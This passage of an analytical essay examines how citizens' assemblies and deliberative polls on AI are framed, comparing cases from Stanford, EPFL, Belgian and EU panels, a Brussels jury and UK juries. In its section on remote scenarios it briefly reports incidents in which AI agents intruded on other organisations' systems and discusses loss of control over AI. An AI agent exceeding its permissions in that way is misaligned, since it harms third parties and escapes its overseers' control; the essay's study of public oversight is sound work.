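Participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses if agents had privacy safeguards or needed a user's final approval. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries they preferred agents that adapt to culture, provided the agents ask rather than guess. Meta's summary gives the direction of these opinions but no percentages, and refers readers to Stanford's report for details.

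The finding about approval illustrates how questions about trade-offs can show which conditions make people accept a product, but not whether they want it to exist. Suppose, with invented figures, that 35% of participants would let an agent pay their bills, and 60% would if it asked for approval first. A company learns that an approval step makes the feature acceptable to many more people. It doesn't learn how many of the 60% would prefer that nobody sold such agents.

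The companies' question probably did not create the preference for approval. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in an earlier survey of more than a thousand people across several world regions, around eight in ten wanted agents to ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if that made the agents slower. The non-profit shared these results with the Forum, but the respondents had not been through the Forum's briefing or discussions.

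The survey also covered what should happen after a mistake. About three-quarters of respondents thought it very important that people get automatic refunds when AI makes a financial error. Nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders primarily accountable. Meta's list of key findings from the Forum includes approval and disclosure but not refunds or liability. Asking how people should use agents naturally leads to answers about controls for the user. Asking who should pay when an agent makes a mistake would have directed attention to what the companies owe.

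Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names the outside academics and non-profits who checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Their review would not necessarily have caught a problem with the choice of trade-offs, because they could have made sure that each trade-off had fair arguments on both sides without changing the list.

The same lab had used a very different remit a month earlier. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll of 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The Act covers algorithms that help make decisions about people, such as hiring software, and not generative AI. The remit was tightly closed around legal duties, and a legislator could match each answer to a section of the statute. Participants in the Forum considered agents mainly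 as their users, while those in this poll could think of themselves as people whom somebody else's software had judged.

### An assembly that chose its own issues

In the same month as the Forum, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days to discuss AI without a set policy question. The AI Center at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that members had eight clusters of issues after two days of talks and workshops. On the third day, small groups argued for the five they considered most important. The assembly merged some clusters, set one aside as a separate theme and kept five issues. On the last day, members wrote proposals for each, some addressed to society and others to policymakers.

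The five issues were the state's role in AI; access and education; work; telling human creations from AI-generated ones; and responsible use. The answers covered a much wider range of subjects than the Forum's. Members asked for a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people would keep meeting in person. A company that asks its customers how they would like to use agents is unlikely to get proposals like these.

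The two exercises took place in the same month, so differences between 2024's chatbots and 2025's agents can't explain the contrast. Nationality might explain some of it, and so might the format, since a deliberative poll collects answers to a questionnaire and this assembly wrote its own text. But the remit also determined the format, because the Swiss organisers wanted proposals and the companies wanted opinions on particular choices.

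The assembly's proposals are less impressive for their specificity. The report counts 20, although its English text numbers only 19. Seven of those create something whose existence a reader could check in five years' time:

- a federal office for AI
- a levy on providers that cause lasting job losses
- a label that certifies human creation
- federal recognition of that label
- a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI
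- an independent audit body backed by legislation
- a federal task force on cybercrime.

Most of the others are requests to encourage, strengthen, promote or raise awareness of something. None of the 19 gives an amount, a rate or a deadline. Even the levy, one of the boldest, does not specify its size or how to establish that a particular provider caused a particular job loss.

The format accounts for some of this vagueness. Five of the ten proposals for policymakers are on the list above, compared with two of the nine for society. Society has no office that can adopt a proposal, so members had nobody in particular to instruct. The authors' right to refuse appears in the column for society, although creating it would presumably require a law.

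Members also had little time to write proposals. They had four days, which Česnulaitytė gives as the average minimum for detailed recommendations, but they used most of that time to learn about AI and choose their issues. The French climate convention also let members write their own measures, but it lasted nine months and had lawyers on hand. Some of its measures were precise enough to include a date, such as a glass deposit system in general use by 2025. Without that much time and legal help, an open question tends to produce a wide range of proposals with little detail.

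An open agenda also did not guarantee that members' main concerns would reach the final list. In their preamble, members called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, but none of the proposals sets such a limit. Before the assembly, the organisers surveyed 734 residents of the region, including the future members. Of these, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% worried about job losses. The five issues included work but not loss of control. The report does not identify the theme that members set aside, so loss of control may have been part of that theme, or it may have been merged into a broader issue.

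The host also retained some influence. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction to AI, which included Swiss initiatives, and spoke again on the second day. One proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research. Its first example is EPFL and its last is Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped develop. In the exit survey, members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which shows that they did not feel steered. But as Barisione argued about Tomorrow's Europe, people may not notice a frame that affects them. However, 57% of people in the earlier survey had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so many members may have wanted to fund public research before they arrived.

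### The charge of citizenwashing

Petit and Oleart accuse the organisers of the Belgian panel, and of a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds, of citizenwashing. They use the term for an institution that creates the appearance of acting on behalf of representative citizens without seriously considering what the citizens say. They argue that technology companies lobbied heavily on the EU's digital policies, that those policies came to reflect the companies' interests, and that organisers then designed panels to lead citizens towards the same policies. In their account, the institutions could then present the citizens' agreement as public support.

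The most troubling evidence is a change of experts. Organisers told Petit and Oleart that they had chosen different experts for the last session to restore the balance, because participants had been very critical of AI in the early sessions. Yet the earlier experts had mostly spoken about AI's potential, and the researchers heard none of them attack it directly. If so, the evidence had not been tilted against AI, and the organisers were correcting the participants' own opinions. They did this in the session when participants finished their messages and experts commented on the drafts. This is hard to defend, because organisers should balance the evidence participants hear and treat any criticism that follows as a finding.

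Agreement with existing policy does not prove manipulation, as Petit and Oleart accept. They object to agreement only where the industry has shaped the policy. But citizens can have their own reasons for wanting Europe to invest in AI, such as jobs for their children or distrust of American companies. The Swiss assembly, which met outside the EU and chose its own issues, also asked for a public AI strategy and research funding. However, a research institute hosted the assembly, which weakens the comparison.

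The Belgian panel also disagreed with EU policy on some points. In *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024), the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU acknowledged "some distance" between members' concerns and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Members were surprised that the Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and they wanted EU policy to take account of AI's use of energy, materials and water. Petit and Oleart write that the panel's economic proposals gave little attention to environmental and social implications, but one of the panel's nine key messages is devoted to the environment. A government that commissions a panel has an interest in showing that the panel was independent. The EU institutions had also agreed on the Act two months before the panel first met, so this criticism could do them little harm.

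Another reply is that every remit must narrow the subject. Sixty people with six days cannot examine the whole of AI, and Petit and Oleart concede that some narrowing is inevitable. Narrowing becomes a problem when the organisers leave out an option that the recipient could have adopted. Belgium could not have stopped the development of AI, so leaving out that option does little damage. EU governments can forbid particular uses, however, and the AI Act already does. "Which uses of AI should Europe prohibit?" would have been narrower than the question the panel received, yet it would have given members who distrusted the technology much more scope to recommend limits on it.

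The researchers used an interpretive method. They took part in events as observers, kept field notes, talked to organisers and participants, and used political theory to make sense of what they saw. They compared notes with each other and with other observers. They could follow only the French-speaking working groups, though interpreters translated the plenary sessions. This method is good for discovering that organisers changed the experts and the reasons they gave for doing so, but it cannot show what the same 60 people would have written with another question or the original experts, because there was no second panel for comparison.

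On this evidence, the organisers of the Belgian panel pointed members in a direction and intervened when members' views became too critical. The evidence that the result served technology companies is much weaker, given what members wrote about monopolies and taxes. The charge that members were both steered and ignored is also somewhat inconsistent, because an institution that has steered citizens into agreeing with it has little reason to ignore them. Nobody observing the three weekends could have known whether the recipients would ignore the panel's messages.

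### Which tasks suit an assembly

If every remit must leave something out, organisers need a way to decide what. One proposal is to divide AI governance into tasks and give assemblies only those that ordinary citizens can do well. Assemblies would set values beforehand and review institutions' conduct afterwards, while specialists would diagnose technical failures.

Suppose an update causes widely used hiring software to reject nearly every applicant over 55. Engineers with access to the system would need to find the cause quickly, and the details might help others exploit the same flaw. An assembly that meets on alternate weekends is badly suited to this job, however intelligent its members are.

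Somebody must also decide what to do in the meantime. The ministry could order employers to switch the software off, which would protect older applicants but leave some employers with thousands of unread CVs. Officials can't wait for an assembly to weigh these harms, but one held a year earlier might have decided that officials may suspend hiring software for up to 30 days when there is strong evidence of discrimination, and that they must publish their reasons. The officials would then be able to act quickly within limits that citizens had set.

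After the crisis, an assembly could judge whether the ministry stayed within those limits and whether it acted soon enough. This requires time and a sense of what the public may reasonably expect from officials, and assemblies have both.

The division is sensible, but a remit about values can easily go wrong as the Belgian one did. If people are asked only what they value, they will say fairness, safety and human contact, and officials won't know what to do differently. The French convention had to apply its concern for social justice to a target and a date, which forced members to say who should bear which burdens. A question about values therefore works better when it is tied to a decision, such as how much evidence of discrimination should be enough to suspend the software.

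Values are also harder to separate from diagnosis than the division suggests. An engineer may report that the software rejects older applicants 4% more often than younger ones and that this is within the normal range. Although the figure is technical, calling it normal is a judgment about how much unequal treatment people should put up with. If specialists make that judgment alone, they may never count a failure as an incident, and an assembly will have nothing to review. The assembly should therefore help set the threshold, even though it has no part in the measurement.

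When an assembly reviews an institution, an outside body such as a parliamentary committee or an auditor should write the remit and choose the witnesses, because the institution has the strongest interest in how the question is worded. A ministry could ask an assembly how it might respond even better next time, which would produce little evidence about whether it had broken its own rules. Members should also be able to demand documents that the ministry has not offered.

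## Starting from distant or imagined futures

Organisers choose both the question and the period in which the discussion is set. Some ask participants to imagine a world with technology that doesn't exist yet, and use stories, collages, plays or accounts of a catastrophe to help them.

### What an imagined future is for

When people talk about AI, they tend to talk about the products they use. A scenario set in 2040 gives them a reason to consider other possibilities. It can also bring out values that a direct question would miss. Someone who writes a story in which a patient's breathing machine stops so that a neighbour can charge a car reveals a specific unfairness they fear, whereas their answer to a direct question might be only that fairness matters. Imagined futures can also help developers notice problems early, when they can still change a plan rather than a finished product.

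There is some evidence that stories widen the range of harms people think of. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, filled in a form on the benefits and harms of an AI system for consumer health. One group went straight to the form. Another began by reading short stories, produced with a language model, in which such a system helped or harmed someone. A third explored the stories in a discussion with simulated experts.

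The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types. In the first group, three types accounted for 79.1% of the answers: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. To measure how widely the answers spread, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that name harm i. H is 0 if everyone names the same type of harm and about 4.09 if the answers spread evenly over all 17. H was 2.33 in the first group, 2.93 among those who read the stories and 3.70 among those who also discussed them. An even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 types, respectively, would give the same figures. Only the discussion group mentioned cultural harms, political harms or violence that technology makes easier. The range of benefits people named widened in much the same way.

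Some of the extra harms may have come straight from the stories or the simulated experts rather than from participants' own imagination. The two people who classified the answers also agreed only moderately with each other. The stories described products similar to existing ones, and such products are much easier to imagine than society in 2050.

Participants who know little about a technology often fill the gaps from films. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular stories about AI are polarised and distract people from what current systems can do. The Belgian AI panel's organisers gave members a list that included *Blade Runner 2049* and *Black Mirror*. Asking for one utopia and one dystopia makes this worse, because most of what a regulator has to decide lies between them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural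 imposition* adds that the division between utopia and dystopia poorly describes AI's possible harms to the global South, and that people should ask whose livelihood is at stake in a given fear.

Participants also tend to take a scenario's technology for granted, because describing daily life with a machine in 2050 means first accepting that somebody built it.

### Collages of 2050

In 2023 the European Commission convened 150 people from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds, the computer-generated environments that companies were then promoting as the metaverse. They met over three weekends between February and April, the second online. The Commission wanted a vision, principles and actions for developing "desirable and fair virtual worlds". Petit and Oleart, who observed both this panel and the Belgian one, point out that the wording excluded doubts about whether to develop such worlds.

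On the second day, organisers asked participants to imagine European virtual worlds in 2050. Working groups used magazine cuttings to make collages of a utopian and a dystopian version. Introductory talks had covered uses of the technology but little about how companies build it, run it or make money from it. On the third day, participants could put questions to a committee of experts, who answered in a short round at the end of the day, after the groups had recorded their first work towards recommendations. An improvisational theatre troupe gave comic answers to the same questions alongside the experts. The whole panel had already spent a weekend meeting as avatars in a virtual world made for the purpose when, in the last working group of the final weekend, a participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse.

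According to Petit and Oleart, the visions from the first weekend became the foundation of the panel's 23 recommendations, each of which set out who should do what and why. More than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. Several called for close cooperation between companies, researchers and EU institutions, and one included a concern that regulation might make European firms less competitive. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies, as secondary to a scheme of rewards.

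The mildness towards companies probably owes more to the rest of the programme than to the collages, since a dystopian collage could just as well have led to demands for bans and fines. Commission staff gave most of the expert input, followed by academics and then by company representatives and IT consultants. Participants toured nine exhibition stands, mainly run by creative agencies, consultancies and technology providers. Renault's director for the industrial metaverse spoke, and organisers showed a three-minute promotional film from the company without presenting a critical view alongside it. The information kit's first example of a benefit was trying on clothes virtually before buying them online.

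The collage exercise better explains why participants found some topics hard to discuss. Petit and Oleart argue that it encouraged people to think about their own relationship with the technology rather than about supply chains, energy use and ownership. A person can picture wearing a headset in 2050, but participants did not yet have the information they needed to picture who would own the servers and what difference that would make.

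Climate Assembly UK also worked towards 2050, and its experts' scenarios, whatever their limits, gave members something definite to disagree about. So 2050 was not necessarily too far away for the virtual worlds panel. The panel could have kept its collages but moved them to the second weekend, after a proper briefing on who builds these systems and how they earn money.

### An AI that rations electricity

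*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury in Brussels on a much narrower future. The jury considered an AI system, not yet built, that would decide which households get electricity during a brownout, when there isn't enough for everyone. The researchers were part of a project on how such software might work, and wanted to know what residents would require of it and what they would forbid.

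Recruiters found 100 volunteers online and in the street, and chose 20 by a lottery that balanced the group. Fourteen came to the first of three eight-hour sessions, 12 to the second, and nine finished the third. The experts were a computer scientist and a legal scholar. No members of energy-sharing initiatives appeared, which Pop Stefanija and Heyman attribute to logistics and their own assumptions about what counts as expertise.

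In one exercise, jurors had to decide which of two fictional types of household should have priority during a brownout. They had little information about the households, and the hypothetical task became an emotional discussion about vulnerability, solidarity and equity. In the final session, they wrote utopian or dystopian stories of up to 15 lines about life with the system. They had to say when and where the story took place, who was there and what was happening. The image generator DALL-E illustrated the stories.

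The jury produced a list of households in order of priority, a list of values in order of priority, and seven conditions that the system must meet:

| Value | What the AI system must do |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Guarantee everyone's primary needs |
| Solidarity | Redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people |
| Safety | Cut nobody off without first validating the situation |
| Impartiality | Exclude certain discriminatory data |
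| Privacy | Collect and process as little data as it can while still working properly |
| Transparency | Give access to its algorithms, in ordinary language, for auditing |
| Justice | Let users object, and take their objections into account |

A few of these conditions would affect an engineer's design. The safety condition rules out a fully automatic cut-off, at least if validation means that a person checks. But the list has no rule for conflicts between conditions. The system can't favour disadvantaged households without knowing which ones they are, and that may require data on income or illness that the privacy condition discourages collecting.

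Pop Stefanija and Heyman are themselves disappointed with the list. They had hoped a jury would improve on the abstract principles that institutions publish about AI, but admit that it produced something very similar, which they blame on the early stage of the technology. Jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would decide, and the researchers couldn't answer because there was no data set, model or plan for using the system. The stories brought out what jurors cared about but didn't supply any of the missing facts.

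The jury also had no opportunity to consider whether the system should exist. The researchers had adopted guidance ethics, a method for finding good ways to introduce a technology into society, with no option to reject it. Early in the planning, they told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all. They thought the question was legitimate but felt bound to keep to AI because it was the subject of their project. One juror complained in a questionnaire that the process was biased, mainly because the jury had never debated whether AI was necessary or desirable.

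The format of the output also excluded the question. All seven conditions begin with a value and continue "the AI system must". A juror who had concluded from the household exercise that people should make these decisions had nowhere to write this. Pop Stefanija and Heyman thought the jurors were starting to accept that some of these dilemmas might be too complex for AI to resolve, but this idea doesn't appear in any of the conditions. An extra line beginning "The AI system must not be used if" would have partly fixed this.

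### A play before the discussion

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used drama for a more modest purpose in 2023, when it commissioned the Centre for Innovative Democracy and Sustainability to hold two public sessions on generative AI. Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance* describes how the centre began with what it called an immersive skit, a short play that set out the issues in context. The play was meant to make a complex subject easier to take in, so that people with different levels of knowledge could start from the same place, "both logically and emotionally". Participants then split into six groups on subjects such as government use of AI, new laws, open data and intellectual property.

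In Brussels, the comedians performed when participants wanted their questions answered. The Taiwanese play came before the policy discussion, which seems a much better place for drama, but nobody measured the play's effect. Most of the participants had a professional background in technology, so they were probably not the people who needed it most.

A play for the whole room also gives everyone the same frame. In Druckman and Nelson's experiment, discussion did not remove the effect of a shared frame. An organiser could write two plays, one about a teacher who has more free evenings because of AI and one about a translator who has lost most of his clients, and let the groups compare them.

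### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

The most disputed imagined futures are those in which AI escapes human control or kills everyone. Critics say that talking about them distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. If they are right, an assembly that began by discussing extinction would end up less concerned about discrimination by hiring software.

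Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines with opening lines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

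The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
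| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible but did not consistently reduce people's worry about other harms. The only evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, about 5% of the scale's range. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. People in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

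These answers come from people who read alone for a few minutes. They are good evidence that people can worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination. But an assembly's time is limited. If the hiring assembly spends one of its four days on superintelligence, it has three left for hiring software, however worried its members remain about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes was similarly careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

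*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical paper from January 2025, breaks the distraction argument into the alleged effects of talking about existential risk, such as more hype and investment. For each effect, it examines whether such talk is the cause and whether the effect would distract anyone from present harms. On hype, it suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused more concern about existential risk. The critics may still be right about a particular ministry or conference, but they would have to show this case by case.

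Messages about catastrophe may have the opposite weakness, in that people hear them and then do nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and communications, argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. They find that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners should probably take that advice, but it matters less to an assembly, whose members have already agreed to attend and don't need to be mobilised. A briefing on fast-moving technology should still allow for people's difficulty with exponential growth.

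### Deliberations about superintelligence

Deliberations devoted to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) or to the loss of control over AI seem to be rare. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a close example, a five-week inquiry into AI that began in late October 2025. It was run by Project Save the World, a group whose members study serious global issues. Members signed up and promised to do some reading before each weekly conversation. The first four conversations were private, and the group filmed and published the fifth.

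Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) calls for more deliberation, through a standing citizens' assembly whose members would be chosen by lot, serve no more than two or three years and work online for several hours a week. The group wanted the assembly to deal with unemployment, environmental damage, propaganda and deepfakes. It also asked that every post on the internet show where it came from, and that people always be able to tell whether they are dealing with AI. Members of the group disagreed about open weights, which means publishing the numbers inside a trained model so that anyone can run it. Some favoured this as a way to decentralise control.

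People who had signed up to discuss AI risk therefore still discussed jobs and deepfakes, much as Hoes and Gilardi's results would suggest. But they were members of a campaigning group who did homework before meeting, which makes them far from a random sample. Their recommendations show what an interested group thinks worth raising, but are little evidence of how a cross-section of the public would answer.

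Citizens chosen by lot have raised the issue of control over AI without being asked. The Swiss assembly described AI as a "good servant, bad master" in the preamble that called for limits on AI's decisions, and according to EPFL, its members wanted a relationship of control rather than dependence. If their remit had been loss of control, they would have had to turn this view into a rule stating which decisions an AI system may never make alone and who should be able to switch it off.

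### Whether these scenarios are too remote

The case against giving such a subject to an assembly is that members can't draw on experience, experts disagree about the basic facts, and no authority is waiting to act on the answer. A similar view was common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. A House of Lords committee later called fears for human existence exaggerated, although it would not rule out catastrophe.

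The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) still described loss of control as hypothetical, defining it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This would require AI capabilities well beyond those of the time, used in ways that undermine control. Some of the experts surveyed thought it implausible, and others thought it likely.

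AI looked much less remote by the autumn of 2026. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) refers to several incidents in which agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development. In five national polls that year, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded the question differently each time, so framing may explain part of that range.

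An intrusion that a company discovers and stops is not a loss of control as the report defined it, but an assembly can still examine it. Members can hear what an agent did, which safeguard failed, how long the company took to notice and whom it told, and they can question the people responsible. The objection is therefore now much weaker against scenarios about agents that get around restrictions. It is stronger against a scenario in which a superintelligence runs the world in 2050, because members would then be in the same position as the people with the magazines and scissors.

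An organiser can also ask about a decision that somebody has to make now. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Its members would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The essay argues from the fact that several company leaders say they want to slow down but none can safely do it alone. The American and Chinese governments are in the same position.

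Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Suppose the stag is worth S to each hunter, the hare is worth H, and a hunter who waits in vain gets nothing. With two hunters, waiting is the better choice when pS > H, where p is the probability that the other hunter stays. If S is 10 and H is 3, each needs to be more than 30% sure that the other will stay. A company that slows down is like the hunter who waits, so anything that makes it more confident that its rivals will also slow down makes a slowdown easier, even without a world government to enforce it.

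Landemore and Tang argue that confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators could do the verifying, but Landemore and Tang doubt that they can reassure a rival government while the companies engage them and define the thresholds they apply. The proposed assembly is meant to provide the independence that the evaluators lack. No citizens' assembly so far has come close to testing whether the Chinese and US governments would trust 100 or 1,000 people chosen by lot.

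A smaller version would not depend on their trust. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests letting an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance. A national assembly could write rules for suspending an AI model, just as one might for hiring software. Its members would need to learn what evaluators can detect and what people who rely on the model would lose if it were suspended, but they would not have to agree on how likely extinction is.

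## Starting from present harms and particular uses

Even a national assembly on whether to suspend an AI model would need its members to learn about a technology that few of them have had to manage. Other organisers start with experiences participants have already had, such as applying for a job or claiming a benefit, and introduce AI afterwards.

### Putting the setting before the technology

Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say in how data is used, drafted guidance on this approach from a workshop in November 2023. According to the draft, public engagement should start from "society, substantive issues, and everyday life". In its four-step framework, organisers first choose the decision to discuss and find a frame that "leads with the context over the technology". They next identify the communities affected and how to invite them, then plan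 what participants will learn, and only then design the discussion and its output.

Suppose a benefits office uses software that flags suspicious claims, and a flag stops the payments. An assembly that began with the office would first discuss what should happen when payments stop: how soon the claimant should be told, who can restore the money, and what the claimant should live on in the meantime. Members don't need to understand machine learning to have a view on these questions. They would then have a standard for judging the software when a computer scientist explained it. If a lecture on error rates came first, they would be more likely to base their standard on what the software can do.

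Starting with the office also lets members compare the software with real officials, who lose files and take weeks to reply, rather than with a perfect human decision-maker.

However, organisers still have to decide whose experience of the setting comes first, as they did with the rejected applicant and the bakery owner. Here the choice might be between a claimant who couldn't pay her rent and an official who has found a gang making false claims.

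Connected by Data's own panel did not test this advice. The organisation convened the People's Panel on AI in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit, in late October and early November 2023. Eleven members of the public attended the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summit, and wrote recommendations. These included a global body to govern AI, a programme to raise public awareness, and training for people whose work AI would change. The recommendations were about AI in general, as one would expect from people who had spent the week at events on that subject.

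### The same trade-off in four settings

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that the setting changes people's answers. In February 2019 the researchers organised two five-day citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, with 18 people each. The question was "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less accurate decisions?"

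On the third and fourth days, jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, choosing job applicants, and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. They had to choose between the same three types of system each time:

- System A, an expert system, was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end.
- System B, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees), was as accurate as a human expert. People could know which factors mattered but not how.
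- System C, which used deep learning, was more accurate than a human expert and gave no explanation.

For each use, witnesses explained the case, and small groups listed each system's advantages and disadvantages. Jurors marked the points they found most important, then voted anonymously and gave up to three reasons. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

| Use | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial explanation) | System C (most accurate) | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
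|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

System C won 33 votes in the kidney case and eight in the criminal justice case, so at least 25 of the 36 jurors chose it in the first but not in the second. It received 56% of the votes across all four uses. A report that "most people prefer accuracy to explanation" would have matched that average but been wrong about hiring and criminal justice.

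The jurors treated the uses differently for reasons of substance rather than wording. One compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where you need to know that you have won but not the order in which the balls came out. In recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they doubted that any job had a single best candidate, and they thought an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, some doubted that AI could judge anything as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. Jurors also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in stroke diagnosis.

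The same people judged all four uses, so the differences between the votes can't come from recruitment, the facilitators or the length of the event, as they could if a health jury in one city had disagreed with a hiring assembly in another. The organisers also kept the accuracy of each type of system the same across the uses, though real systems would vary.

The witnesses differed between uses. For the medical uses, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from the Stroke Association, who could speak for the people the decisions affect. For the other two, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would be using the systems. At least one juror, in Coventry, drew on testimony to explain a vote, writing that, according to the evidence, most stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Van der Veer and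 colleagues acknowledge that the difference in witnesses may have affected the votes, but it is hard to say in which direction. A rejected job applicant, had one testified, might have asked for an explanation, widening the gap between medicine and hiring, or might have been angrier about the mistake itself and wanted a more accurate system.

The order of the uses could also have mattered, and comparing the two juries can't rule this out because both followed the same process. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey study, avoided this problem by showing people five applications of AI in random order. Respondents used a slider to set the balance between accuracy and explanation, and they also put accuracy first overall. But they did not have the juries' days of testimony and discussion.

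The two juries agreed closely on medicine but not on hiring. Manchester's jurors split evenly on recruitment, with six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B. A labour ministry that had run only the Coventry jury would have reported a clear public preference. With just one jury per city, nobody can tell whether the cities differed or a few persuasive jurors swayed one group.

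The trade-off itself was also a frame, because in all four uses jurors had to accept that a better explanation meant a less accurate decision. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, so the trade-off does not always exist. Leaving it out can also mislead. They cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred AI that can explain itself, but the physicians did not have to give up any accuracy for it.

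Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set rules on explanations for each field rather than a single rule for all AI decisions. The result supports this, at least for medicine and criminal justice. It also suggests that the labour ministry should ask its assembly about hiring directly, because people's views on "decisions made by AI" are a poor guide to what they want when they apply for a job.

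### Biometrics in Britain and automated decisions in Colorado

A year after the juries, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the 50 members of its Citizens' Biometrics Council what is acceptable in the use of biometric technologies. These technologies identify people or infer things about them from their faces, voices or other physical features. The council met during 2020, first in person and then online because of the pandemic. Police forces were already trying out facial recognition in public places, so members were considering a harm, or at least a fear, that already existed. They called for stronger laws, an independent body to oversee the technology, and minimum standards for its design and use.

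The question left members free to reject some uses, but biometrics is still a family of technologies rather than a particular setting. It includes both unlocking a phone with your face, which you can decline to do, and a police camera that scans everyone in a shopping street. Members asked about the whole family have to draw such distinctions themselves, and some of their recommendations will inevitably be broad enough to cover both uses.

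The Colorado AI Act treated a system as "high-risk" if it influenced important decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care, according to the University of Denver. The Act therefore gave the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab a ready-made way to frame its October 2025 deliberative poll on the law around familiar settings. Participants discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, along with consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use these systems.

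The lab compared its 202 national participants with a control group of 273, and its 52 Colorado participants with a control group of 67. All the participants considered proposals from the same Act, so the poll can't show what they would have wanted if they had started from, say, the cost to small landlords of complying with it.

The Colorado sample is also small. For a percentage p from a random sample of n people, the usual margin of error is

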